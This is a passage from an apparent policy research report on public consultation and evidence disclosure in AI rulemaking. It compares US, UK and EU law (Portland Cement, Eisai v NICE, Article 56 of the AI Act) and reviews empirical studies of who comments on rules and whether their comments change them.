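The models also assume that the regulator wants the right answer and judges its own accuracy fairly. An official who already favours a rule can claim a variance of 4 when an honest figure would be 36, which cuts a comment's weight from a half to a tenth. Critics can dispute the lower figure if the tests are public, but if the tests are secret, the official in effect decides how much weight outsiders' comments get.

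A regulator's own preferences can sometimes be useful, however. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2025) models an outsider who produces information for the government. An agency with suitable policy preferences can get better information from the outsider than a political leader could. For example, a sceptical safety agency might demand stronger proof from a developer than a minister eager to see the product released would. But in Tai's model, the agency may also keep leaders from receiving or acting on information they would otherwise have used. The public would find it hard to tell whether a secretive agency was raising the standard of evidence or protecting its own policy.

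### Information capture

An extra comment can do no harm under the weighting rule, because a useless one gets no weight and the rule leaves out the work officials must do to read it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, built a theory of regulatory capture on that reading burden.

Her argument starts from the fact that people may send a US agency as much material as they like. Courts limit the length of briefs, which forces lawyers to pick their best points, but people commenting on a rule don't have to be selective, and the agency has to do the reading. The law requires it to consider everything it receives, and court rulings encourage participants to submit too much rather than too little. A company with enough money therefore keeps sending comments, technical appendices and follow-up memos, and keeps asking for meetings.

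As the record grows, poorer groups find it harder to keep up and harder to explain to donors why a dispute over technical details is worth the money, so some drop out. Those groups would have told the agency which of the company's points were wrong or irrelevant. Without them, the agency is left with a large amount of material from the company's side, which can also threaten to sue.

Older theories of regulatory capture assume that officials want campaign money or a future job. Wagner describes capture by overwhelming officials with information, which works even on those determined to resist it and can happen when the dominant companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. An agency can overwhelm outsiders in the same way. Wagner also counts secrecy among the things that make it harder for others to participate, so a government that publishes a long technical record without its central tests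 hinders outsiders both by the record's length and by what it leaves out.

Wagner worked mainly from American pollution and toxics rules. The evidence from AI is less worrying so far. Tran and colleagues compared equally long comments about AI and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone enable information capture. However, they counted citations in public dockets, so the finding is reassuring about those but is weak evidence about private meetings or the material that developers give directly to government testers.

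Some of Wagner's remedies would suit frontier AI. She proposes that courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has engaged vigorously with its rule, which would give officials a reason to help weaker groups stay involved. She also suggests setting dominant companies against one another. A rival developer has the staff to spot an exaggerated claim about testing costs and may gain from exposing it. A rival is less likely to speak up when every developer would benefit from the exaggeration.

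### Should uninformed preferences count?

Wagner is concerned with people who send agencies too much technical material. A separate dispute is about people who send none and only tell an agency what they want. Often thousands of them submit text written by a campaign group.

Farina and colleagues argue that officials drafting rules should rarely give mass comments any weight. They sort people's preferences by how much thought went into them. Spontaneous preferences are immediate reactions. For example, 81% of Americans in one survey said they knew little or nothing about the new health insurance exchanges, yet more than half had already formed a low opinion of the government's ability to run them. Group-framed preferences come from an organisation the person trusts, and mass comments mostly express these. Informed preferences rest on reasonably accurate information and arguments from both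 sides. Adaptive preferences are informed preferences that a person has adjusted to what is workable.

An election counts all preferences equally because voters do not have to give reasons. A rule has to rest on reasons, and Farina and colleagues think this is true even when the decision is largely about values. They also think mass comments are a poor guide to public opinion, because campaign groups write to their own supporters and some supporters write back repeatedly. In rulemakings on mercury pollution and polar bears, people who each sent more than one form comment, and in some cases more than 300, accounted for over half of the emailed comments.

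Farina and colleagues also argue that people might change their minds if they knew more. In one experiment, most participants wanted to cut US foreign aid, but after learning how small a share of the budget it took, most wanted to increase it. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that information does not always have this effect. In their view, politicians who oversee an agency may properly respond to public pressure from mass comments, but the officials drafting the rule should look for reasons in them.

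On questions of fact, the weighting rule gives a thousand copies of one letter no more weight than a single copy, because the variance is still 36. If a thousand people instead made independent estimates, each with a variance of 36, the average would have a variance of 0.036 and would outweigh the regulator's tests by more than a hundred to one. In *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, Herz (2021) asks what mass comments add if agencies read comments instead of counting them.

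In *Should Mass Comments Count?*, Mendelson (2013) argues that mass comments can alert officials to something they have missed, such as strong resistance to a rule or a widespread misunderstanding of it. She accepts that a consultation is not a vote, but thinks a large volume of comments should make officials think again, perhaps prompt a proper study of public opinion, and receive at least a brief reply. She also warns that excluding comments because a group organised them would make the remaining ones less representative. Companies pay professionals to draft their comments, and those comments are not discounted for being organised.

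Demanding informed comments puts individuals and small businesses at a disadvantage, as Farina and colleagues accept. Supporters of informed comment usually give this problem less attention than it deserves. Walls (2014), an executive at the main American chemical industry association, called Farina and colleagues' analysis "sensible" in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*. The association's members can afford toxicologists and lawyers, so they do well under any standard that rewards documentation.

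Bagley makes a more sweeping objection to the democratic case in *The Procedure Fetish*, where he calls the claim that strict procedures make agencies legitimate and accountable "overdrawn and harmful". In a shorter version for the Niskanen Center, he proposes judging government's legitimacy by "how well it works". This is a fair warning against consultation that delays a useful rule and changes nothing. His standard is harder to apply to frontier AI, because the public can judge how well a regulator works only if it can see some of the results. A regulator that withholds both its tests and its reasons can't easily appeal to its performance.

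Mendelson is more persuasive on values, mainly because her claim is modest. Officials can find out why people sent 10,000 form letters without believing that the letters represent the public. If they want to know what the public thinks, a representative survey or a panel of citizens who have heard the evidence would tell them more.

Withholding evidence also makes it harder to correct commenters' mistakes. In her essay for The Regulatory Review, Mendelson recalls a US rule on switches to turn off car airbags. People wrote to demand the right to disconnect their airbags, largely because of unfounded fears about the danger. The Department of Transportation held focus groups and decided to correct the misconceptions through a public information campaign rather than allow widespread disconnection. It could run such a campaign because it was free to explain the facts. If the facts about a frontier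 model are classified, officials can tell worried commenters that they are mistaken but can't explain why.

Farina and colleagues' standard also assumes that commenters could have informed themselves, but the public cannot study the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. If a government keeps such evidence secret and then discounts a comment as uninformed, it penalises the commenter for its own decision. Under Farina and colleagues' "No Bread and Circuses" principle, a democratic government should not actively encourage participation that it does not value, or invite newcomers without the support they need to take part meaningfully. A regulator that cannot release its evidence should therefore tell people, before they write, which questions they can still help to answer.

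## What must a government disclose before it makes a rule?

The law partly determines whether officials may withhold evidence from the people they consult. A government can have a duty to invite comment before a rule takes effect and a duty to disclose the evidence behind the rule. In the United States, Congress created the duty to invite comment, and judges added the duty to disclose evidence. English law imposes no general duty to consult, but officials who do consult must usually disclose a good deal of their evidence. The EU treaties provide for broad consultation but let the Commission decide most of the details, including how much evidence to release.

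### The American duty to show technical data

Most federal rules fall under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give notice, take comments and explain the final rule. The National Archives text of the section doesn't mention the agency's own data. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus*, a 1973 case about dust, judges began to require agencies to release that data.

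In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. It relied partly on its own tests, but released only a brief summary of the results before adopting the limit. According to the court opinion on Justia, manufacturers didn't get the details until April 1972, four months after EPA adopted the limit. One company gave them to an engineer, Ralph Striker. EPA had used a test at a Pennsylvania plant to show that the limit was achievable, reporting 0.202 pounds per ton. Striker concluded that sampling errors had halved the result, and he calculated a corrected figure of about 0.404, which is above the limit.

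The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to national rules, sent the standard back to EPA. The judges held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. They also told EPA to respond to Striker's analysis, which it had added to the file without a reply. Striker found the error because he could see how EPA had done its tests, even though he had no better data than the government.

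The judges said that if a statutory deadline makes early disclosure impossible, an agency may release material as it becomes available and take comments after issuing the rule, which can stay in force meanwhile. An agency can also ignore an objection that doesn't explain why the alleged mistake might have affected the result. But the judges would not let EPA's lawyers play down the tests in court, because EPA had cited the tests as a basis for the rule when it proposed and adopted it.

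The D.C. Circuit (2008), as this court is known, applied the duty to partly secret studies in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had made rules for sending broadband over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would drown out their signals. It relied on five field studies by its own engineers and put them in the public file with passages blacked out. The FCC called these passages internal communications that it had not relied on. The judges read them in private and found summaries of test data, analysis of the methods and scientific recommendations. One heading that the FCC had left visible, above a blacked-out page, was "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL". (BPL is broadband over power lines.)

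The court ruled that the FCC could not rely on studies while hiding the parts that might count against its decision. It ordered the agency to release the studies in full and take comments on them.

The court called its holding narrow, and some of its limits matter for AI. The duty covers only studies that the agency relied on. Challengers must also show that the secrecy harmed them, meaning that they would have had something useful to say. The radio operators could show this because the FCC had left some headings visible. Someone who knows only that a secret evaluation exists would find it much harder. The FCC had not claimed that releasing the studies would raise any other confidentiality problem, so the court did not have to decide what happens when an agency has a real secret to protect.

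Judge Tatel, who agreed with the ruling, added that courts need the complete record too, because a court that sees only favourable evidence can't tell whether a decision was reasonable. But he noted that an agency can keep a study out of the record by declining to rely on it. A regulator with a secret model evaluation could do this and defend its rule with published research alone. Its officials would still have read the evaluation, and outsiders couldn't tell how much it had influenced them.

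### Judge Kavanaugh's objection

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, accepted the result only because precedent bound him. He wrote that the disclosure duty had a "shaky legal foundation", because section 553 requires a notice, a chance to comment and a statement of basis and purpose, but not disclosure of the agency's data. He also relied on *Vermont Yankee*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court held that courts may not impose more procedure on agencies making rules than section 553 requires. In his view, judges had gradually turned a simple process into a slow one. He allowed that disclosure might be good policy in some cases.

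The majority replied that *Vermont Yankee* concerned procedures with no basis in any statute. Section 553 does give people a right to comment, and the majority thought that right meant little if commenters could not see the studies behind a rule.

Kavanaugh has the better argument about the words of section 553, but the majority better explains what makes a comment useful. Tatel's reasoning may be harder to overturn because it rests on a different section of the Act, which requires courts to review "the whole record". But it would help the public less, because a court could read a secret evaluation without letting every commenter see it. Kavanaugh joined the Supreme Court in 2018, and the duty to disclose technical data still rests on lower-court decisions, so a regulator could make a respectable argument against it.

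### When American agencies need not ask

Section 553 does not apply to a rule to the extent that it involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". This exception doesn't depend on secrecy, so officials can invoke it even when all their evidence is public. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, proposed limiting the exception to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret, but section 553 still has the broader wording. Under the narrower version, officials could still have withheld a classified threshold for dangerous models, but a rule about AI would not have been exempt merely because it affected foreign countries.

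Courts can reject an overly broad claim to the foreign affairs exception. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe a ruling that year on changes to immigration appeals. The government had argued that the changes involved foreign affairs, but a federal district court rejected the argument because it would have exempted essentially any immigration rule. The government has appealed. By the court's reasoning, the government would probably have a stronger case for exempting a rule about foreign access to American models than one requiring American developers to send test results to an American agency.

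An agency can also skip prior comment for "good cause" if seeking it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it must publish its reasons. Courts have treated this exception as essentially an emergency procedure. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite an example from the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the Act, in which aviation officials learn from an accident investigation that they must change a safety rule at once. It would closely resemble a case in which a government test found a serious danger in a model days before its release. The argument for skipping comment would be much weaker for a permanent reporting rule that officials had spent a year drafting.

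The need for speed may sometimes be enough to justify using the exception. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) mentions a case in which officials had used it for decades to set weekly limits on crop sales, because they could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. An agency might make the same argument about a list of frontier models. A statutory deadline isn't enough by itself, but one too tight for the agency to follow the usual procedure might be. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that Congress could also settle the matter by authorising interim final rules for updates to the definition.

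Agencies can also issue guidance without first seeking public comment. Section 553 exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy", which in principle do not bind anyone. An agency could therefore publish advice on how developers should test their models, and developers who depend on the government's goodwill might treat it as an order.

Export controls have a broader exemption. Congress can exempt a statute from section 553 only if it does so expressly (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 expressly exempts export-control functions from section 553 and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. BIS can therefore choose whether to invite comment on its controls, as it has done for AI chips. Judges derived the duty to disclose technical data from section 553, so that duty does not apply either,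 and the exemption from judicial review removes the usual way of enforcing it.

Agencies may still invite comment on rules covered by these exceptions, and some have. ACUS urged them to do so for military and foreign affairs rules wherever appropriate. From 1971, the Department of Health and Human Services had a policy of inviting comment on rules about grants, benefits and contracts, which section 553 also exempts. It dropped the policy in March 2025, saying that the extra procedure was costly and made it harder to adapt quickly.

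### How often agencies use the exceptions

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that about 31% of the final rules federal agencies issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had not gone through notice and comment, Hart-Curran and Kranz report. Agencies have long issued many minor rules this way, so the figure alone doesn't show that the Trump administration broke with earlier practice. The administration's legal arguments are better evidence of a change. Beginning in February 2025, the White House told agencies to identify rules that recent Supreme Court decisions had made unlawful and to repeal them without comment, even where no court had ruled on the rule in question. Few agencies have relied on that argument so far.

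Agencies often promise to consider comments after an interim final rule takes effect. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a 2020 study which found that agencies had never issued a final version of about 60% of the interim final rules they had made since the early 1990s. People who commented on those rules may never have received a formal answer.

A court may also have little remedy to offer when an agency wrongly skips a comment period. In July 2025, EPA used an interim final rule to delay some pollution requirements for steel plants. Environmental groups challenged its claim that it had good cause to skip prior comment, but EPA took comments and issued a final version that December. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule. It reasoned that even if EPA had lacked good cause, the later comment period left the court with no meaningful relief to give. An agency can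 therefore keep a rule in effect for several months before holding the comment period it should have held first. In that time, developers could release a whole generation of frontier AI models.

### Fair consultation in the United Kingdom

English common law imposes no general duty to consult. A duty may come from a statute, a promise or an established practice, and officials who choose to consult without being obliged to must still do it fairly. Courts judge fairness by the four Gunning principles, which Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) traces to the arguments of Stephen Sedley, then counsel in a case against the London borough of Brent. In the wording given by Care England's *Moseley v Haringey LB* (2022), officials must:

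- consult at a "formative stage", while responses can still influence the outcome;
- give "sufficient reasons for any proposal to permit of intelligent consideration and response";
- allow "adequate time" for people to consider the proposal and respond;
- take the responses "conscientiously" into account in the final decision.

The second principle creates the duty to disclose. It is looser than the American duty because it refers to reasons, not technical studies. But it can also cover more, since people may need to know about things other than data.

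In *Moseley* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered a consultation by the London borough of Haringey, which had a statutory duty to consult on a draft scheme for council tax relief. Haringey presented only its preferred option, a cut in relief of between 18% and 22% for all claimants. The court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful because residents also needed to know about the alternatives Haringey had rejected. UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) reports that this was the first time Britain's highest court had approved the Gunning principles. The judges declined to order a new consultation because they thought it would be disproportionate, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014).

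A government consulting on AI could disclose all its test results and still breach this principle. If it had considered both compulsory testing and a reporting duty but told the public only about the reporting duty, people might not realise they could argue for testing.

### The working model in Eisai v NICE

*Eisai v NICE* (2008) is the more useful case on technical evidence. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England and Wales on which treatments are worth their cost, had approved Eisai's Alzheimer's drug, Aricept, only for limited use. Its decision depended on a computer model that estimated the drug's cost for each extra year of life it provided, adjusted for quality of life. NICE generally accepted treatments costing up to about £20,000 for each such year and did not normally recommend those above about £30,000.

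NICE gave consultees a read-only copy of the model. They could look at it but could not change the assumptions and run it again.

Suppose, for example, that the model puts a drug's cost at £32,000 and assumes that an average patient takes it for three years, but the manufacturer thinks two years is more realistic. With a read-only copy, the manufacturer can explain why it disagrees, but it can't find out whether the change would bring the cost down to £31,500, which would still be too high, or to £29,000, which might get the drug approved. NICE could fairly reply that the company had not shown that the mistake mattered. The judges in *Portland Cement* allowed agencies to dismiss objections for that reason, and Striker could meet their standard only because he had enough detail to recalculate the result.

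NICE argued that it owed confidentiality to the academics who built the model, and that releasing a working version would add two or three months to its process. The Court of Appeal ruled against it. According to the case digest *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health*, Lord Justice Richards said that fairness depended on the context and did not always require officials to disclose everything significant, but that the importance of the missing material weighed heavily. The model was central to the decision, and the read-only copy put companies at a significant disadvantage in challenging it. He gave little weight to a few months' delay in an already long process. NICE's openness about its other evidence did not help its case, because it showed how important the exercise was.

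The court ordered NICE to release the working version to all consultees within 14 days after the deadline for a further appeal. Consultees had 42 days to respond after receiving it, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to hear NICE's appeal. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE then accepted that it had to release working models on request.

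*Eisai* does not give every consultee a right to every official model. Brasted and Dedman's *A model consultation?* quotes Richards's remark that the outcome depended on applying well-established principles that were not really in dispute. NICE had promised unusual transparency, and its consultees included companies whose sales depended on the result. The following year, the Court of Appeal found the facts of a dispute over airport charges too different for *Eisai* to apply. A government consulting the whole country on AI policy could argue that the same level of disclosure would be excessive.

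### Evidence that someone else owns

A few months after *Eisai*, NICE was back in court over a cost model, in a dispute closer to the problem of a confidential model evaluation. Servier, a drug company, wanted NICE to recommend its osteoporosis treatment more widely. NICE's model predicted fractures using formulas that belonged to Professor John Kanis, a medical researcher who had supplied them on condition that they stayed confidential. The High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009) notes that even the members of the NICE committee making the recommendation had not seen the model.

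NICE conceded that the model was important and that its process had lacked transparency. It also withdrew its argument that Servier had received enough other material to comment intelligently, and relied instead on its promise of confidentiality. NICE's chairman, Sir Michael Rawlins, argued that if NICE refused confidential evidence, it would lose important information about new drugs, and if it broke its promises, nobody would trust it again. The judge agreed that NICE could not break its promise, except perhaps under a court order.

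Officials who test frontier models under voluntary agreements could make the same argument, and it has some force. But it makes the original promise very important, because agreeing to keep everything secret, perhaps years before anyone proposes a rule, limits what the public can see in a later consultation. The agreement could instead let the government publish its methods and main results and withhold only the details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

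In 2010 the Court of Appeal told NICE to make a fresh decision about Servier's drug, but for a separate reason. According to the case digest *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, the deciding issue in that appeal was the treatment of data from part of a clinical trial.

### The European Union's broad promise

Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to hold broad consultations with the "parties concerned". It also requires the EU institutions to give citizens and representative associations a chance to express and publicly exchange their views. It does not set a comment period or list the documents the Commission must publish.

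Under its own guidelines, the Commission normally invites feedback for four weeks on important draft implementing acts, which are binding measures that fill in the details of an EU law. The draft regulation on AI Office enforcement proceedings, to which the Future of Life Institute responded, was one of these. The guidelines allow exceptions. Because the Commission wrote them itself, a company complaining of a missing feedback period would probably have a weaker case than an American company that could cite section 553.

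Codes of practice have still looser rules. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the AI Office "may invite" national authorities and all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up a code. Civil society groups, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". Nobody has a right to take part, and developers have a more direct role than the groups that might check their claims.

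Under Article 56, the AI Office must aim for codes that "take due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", including the people affected. Officials could try to do that without inviting those people to a meeting. MediaLaws criticises the Commission's drafting process partly on the ground that Article 56 calls for the "involvement of all interested parties", which is more than the article requires. The criticism may be right on democratic principle, but a legal challenge based on this wording would be difficult to win.

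Article 56 requires the AI Office and a board of member-state representatives to publish their assessment of whether a code is adequate. That assessment concerns the finished code, so it comes too late to help people comment on a draft. The Commission may also approve a code by an implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. If it did, it would usually publish a draft for feedback.

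Neither Article 11 nor Article 56 creates a duty like the one in *Portland Cement* to disclose technical evidence. EU law does require binding acts to state the reasons on which they are based. People can also request documents under the EU's access regulation, but institutions must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. They must also protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. A model evaluation could fall under both exceptions.

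### If a rule rested on a confidential model evaluation

Suppose government testers find that an unreleased model can help people break into power plant control systems. In response, a regulator proposes that every frontier developer report such results within three days. The model's developer supplied it in confidence, and the regulator does not want to publish the evaluation.

Under ordinary American rulemaking, the regulator would have to publish the proposal and take comments. Settled D.C. Circuit law would also require it to disclose the technical studies it relied on. If the rule fell within the exemption for export controls, the regulator would clearly have neither duty. The law is unsettled if section 553 applies but the evaluation contains real secrets. A court would probably read the evaluation in private, as the judges did with the FCC's studies, and ask whether the regulator could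 have released more. The most likely compromise seems to be a public account of the method and results with the dangerous details removed. The US nuclear regulator has done something similar with security rules for power plants.

A British minister who consulted on the proposal would have to give enough reasons for consultees to respond intelligently. After *Eisai*, inconvenience would be a poor excuse for withholding central evidence. The promise to the developer might be a better one. A court would probably want to know how heavily the minister had relied on the evaluation, whether officials had asked the developer to release them from the promise, and what they could have published anyway. The court would be unlikely to order the government to hand over a working copy of the model and the test, the literal equivalent of what Eisai received. A detailed published report, like those UK AISI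 already produces for some models, might be enough, although consultees could not rerun the test.

For an EU implementing act, the Commission would have to consult broadly, give reasons and protect the developer's trade secrets. Neither Article 11 nor Article 56 expressly requires it to release the evaluation. It could probably publish the draft for four weeks with only a general description of what the testers found. Anyone challenging the act would do better to attack its stated reasons than to demand the evaluation.

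If the AI Office put the reporting duty into a code of practice instead, it could invite the developer of the tested model to help draft the text. The developer is one of the companies the duty is meant to restrain, and it might well know the test results, while the academics and civil society groups supporting the process would have no right to see them.

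## Who comments on AI rules, and what do their comments change?

Individuals send most of the comments that US agencies receive about AI, but organisations send most of the long ones. Agencies often reply to comments without changing the rule, and researchers disagree about who benefits when a rule does change. Most of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as air pollution, because many AI consultations have not yet led to a binding rule.

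### Who responds

*Lost in Translation* counts the responses to three government consultations on AI. Australia asked about responsible AI in mid-2023. In early 2024, the United States asked about open model weights and Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for ethical AI.

| Respondents | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 161 | 1 |
| Firms | 30 | 106 | 18 |
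| Universities and research groups | 25 | 66 | 42 |
| Nonprofits | 17 | 65 | 3 |
| Trade associations | 9 | 30 | not counted separately |
| Government bodies | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Other | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Australia received 510 submissions and published 447 of them. Some shares for Australian groups differ between the study's text and its table, but only the table's counts add up to 447.

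How each government asked for comments helps explain who responded. Colombia's ministry took comments for nine days. It had released the draft two days earlier and did not link to it from the call for comments, so people who already followed the subject had a large advantage. Its form also asked respondents about their line of work, so a professor writing on her own behalf would probably count under universities. The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia allowed two months and also held 12 roundtables and online meetings.

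Far less than 1% of the population responded in any of the three countries. *Lost in Translation* argues that people who respond to public consultations tend to be insiders who already have a voice in the capital.

Tran and colleagues studied many more US consultations in a November 2026 paper. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "open weight model". From the 208 results, they kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. The 13,698 comments on these dockets included 146 unpublished ones that the researchers requested under freedom of information law.

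The researchers then removed every comment shorter than two pages, 10,452 in all. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these, and nearly all the rest were form letters. Individuals therefore wrote at least 61% of everything the agencies received. But among the 2,664 comments that remained after all the filters, businesses were the largest group, with 709.

The filter makes sense for a study of evidence, since few people add citations to a 100-word comment. But it removes most people who wrote mainly to say what they wanted, so the results describe organised commenters and provide very little information about the public.

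### How much evidence commenters supply

Tran and colleagues first marked the citations in about 100 comments by hand to identify the evidence the comments used. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, separate instructions for extracting links, footnotes and reference lists. About four-fifths of the citations the model extracted matched the ones marked by hand, and it found between 81% and 90% of the hand-marked citations. The researchers sorted 26,540 cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and more than half were websites.

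In this collection, a comment twice as long as another had about 2.4 times as many citations, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare commenters at equal length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. At the same length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies had between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many as those from businesses, and comments from trade associations had 1.7 times as many. Individuals' comments had 38% fewer than businesses' comments.

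Universities differed most from businesses in how often they cited research articles. They cited research at 7.84 times the rate of businesses in the paper's text, but at 8.16 times in a chart. The table of results supports the lower figure. In the logarithmic model, universities have a coefficient of 0.348 for citing websites, plus 1.711 more for citing research. These add up to 2.059, and e^2.059 is 7.84. Other ratios in the text also match the table better than the chart, so the chart probably comes from a slightly different version of the model. The difference hardly matters, because the chart's margin of error runs from 4.6 to 14.6.

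Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of the businesses they often represent, and government documents at about twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their own positions informally while their associations make the legal argument. An official who read only the firms' comments would underestimate how well industry had documented its case.

About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when they were cited. All the groups relied on preprints to a similar extent after the researchers adjusted for comment length and differences between organisations. Of the 921 distinct preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. If officials refused to consider unreviewed research, they would lose a good deal of the current evidence on AI, but accepting it means they have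 to judge its quality themselves.

A business can tell an agency a lot while citing little. For example, a developer might describe the results of its own unpublished tests in two paragraphs without a link. The study would count those paragraphs as containing no evidence, even if they were the most useful in the docket. The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments, such as reports and research papers. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so this probably didn't affect the averages much. But technical appendices are one way a company could achieve information capture, and the study was not designed to detect them.

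### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using the political scientist Roger Pielke's typology of the roles experts play when a decision involves uncertainty and conflicting values. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and supplies evidence that narrows the choice. An honest broker supplies evidence that widens or clarifies the choice. A science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others.

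Suppose a government is considering whether to require tests of frontier models before release. An issue advocate might argue for the requirement and cite evidence that tests find dangerous capabilities. An honest broker might compare tests with incident reporting and legal liability, and explain what each would cost. A science arbiter might estimate how often tests miss a capability that the model has.

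The researchers class businesses as issue advocates because businesses cited less of every kind of evidence and relied mostly on websites. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because those groups cited every kind of source more often than businesses did. Universities and government bodies come closer to science arbiters, since they specialise in the evidence their own institutions produce.

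The data do not fully support these labels, because the study did not record which policies a comment supported or why it cited a source. A campaign group that wants compulsory licensing could cite fifty papers, laws and news articles, all in favour of licensing, and the figures would make it look like an honest broker when it was acting as an issue advocate. A company that cited only one source, a thorough review of every option, might be an honest broker but look like an issue advocate. To assign the roles properly, someone would have to read the comments and record how many options each one took seriously.

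The results on self-citation are more informative because they concern particular organisations. Tran and colleagues counted a self-citation whenever a commenter cited its own website or a paper written or co-written by one of its own people. More than half of the 779 commenters in this analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

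Citing one's own work is often reasonable. A university that has spent three years testing models should tell officials what it found. But when the same few organisations cite themselves in docket after docket, an official may mistake a long list of references for broad agreement when much of the evidence comes from one source. Agencies can check for this by counting how many separate organisations produced the evidence for a claim.

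In the paper's table, 40.3% of the academic works that universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. The table therefore doesn't support the discussion's further claim that business commenters most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it was still in preprint, compared with 38.5% for universities.

### Do comments change the rules?

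Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied. They say they could not measure what agencies did with it because many of the consultations have produced no regulation to examine. The best evidence on how comments affect binding rules comes from outside AI.

Early studies of American rulemaking found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that they did. The best-known result comes from Jason and Susan Webb Yackee in 2006. As Fan and Yao summarise it in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not.

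The Yackees examine each rule as a whole and check whether its content moved as a group of commenters wanted. This can reveal a pattern across many rules, but it cannot identify which clauses changed or separate the effect of a company's written comment from that of its meetings with officials. A rule may also move towards what businesses want because they were right about the costs. Tran and colleagues cite a related point by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture.

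In a 2026 study, Alexander Love tracked changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to that text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

Anyone who counts how often an agency mentions a group will therefore overestimate that group's influence. But an unchanged text doesn't prove that officials ignored the comment. They have to answer significant objections, including wrong ones, and commenters who support the proposal want the text to stay as it is. In the other third of cases the text changed, but the agency might have made the same change without the comment.

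### An audit of environmental rules

Fan and Yao examined each obligation in a proposed rule separately, checking whether commenters had addressed it and whether EPA had changed it in the final rule. They did this because a long proposal may contain hundreds of obligations, and an agency can change one without changing the rest. For example, it can extend the deadline for reporting an emission from 30 days to 45.

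The researchers chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, some at random and others because they had attracted unusual attention. They used software to pick out sentences with words such as "must" and "may not", and GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to check whether each sentence imposed an obligation. They then used a language model to judge which of 70,075 comments addressed which obligations, and whether the comments supported or opposed them. A program compared the wording of the proposed and final rules. The researchers checked samples from each step by hand. They found 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of the rulemakings and none that they could verify in the other seven.

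EPA revised 69% of the 168 obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. But a controversial rule may change a lot throughout, whatever people write about a particular clause. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. The data are reasonably compatible with any value in that range, including 1, which would mean no association. Heavy comment on a clause might therefore almost triple the odds of revision or have no effect.

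Commenters addressed 684 of the obligations. Even if EPA had revised all of them, they would account for only about 11% of its revisions. Fan and Yao think most changes probably result from other forces, such as White House review, officials' own technical reconsideration, legal deadlines and the threat of litigation.

The 11% figure probably understates the role of comments. More than half of the comments EPA receives consist only of an attached file, and organisations often submit theirs this way. Fan and Yao recovered the text of only a sample of the attachments, and only about a third of the comments in the 36 rulemakings were usable. Some obligations that appear to have drawn no comment may have drawn detailed ones from companies. A comment might also persuade EPA to rethink a whole programme and therefore rewrite dozens of clauses that the commenter never mentioned.

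Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made little difference to whether EPA revised it. EPA revised 62% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68% of those that had at least one supporter, a gap that could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that officials add up support and opposition and follow the majority. But some obligations had both supporters and opponents, and the audit recorded only whether EPA changed an obligation, not whether it made the change commenters had asked for.

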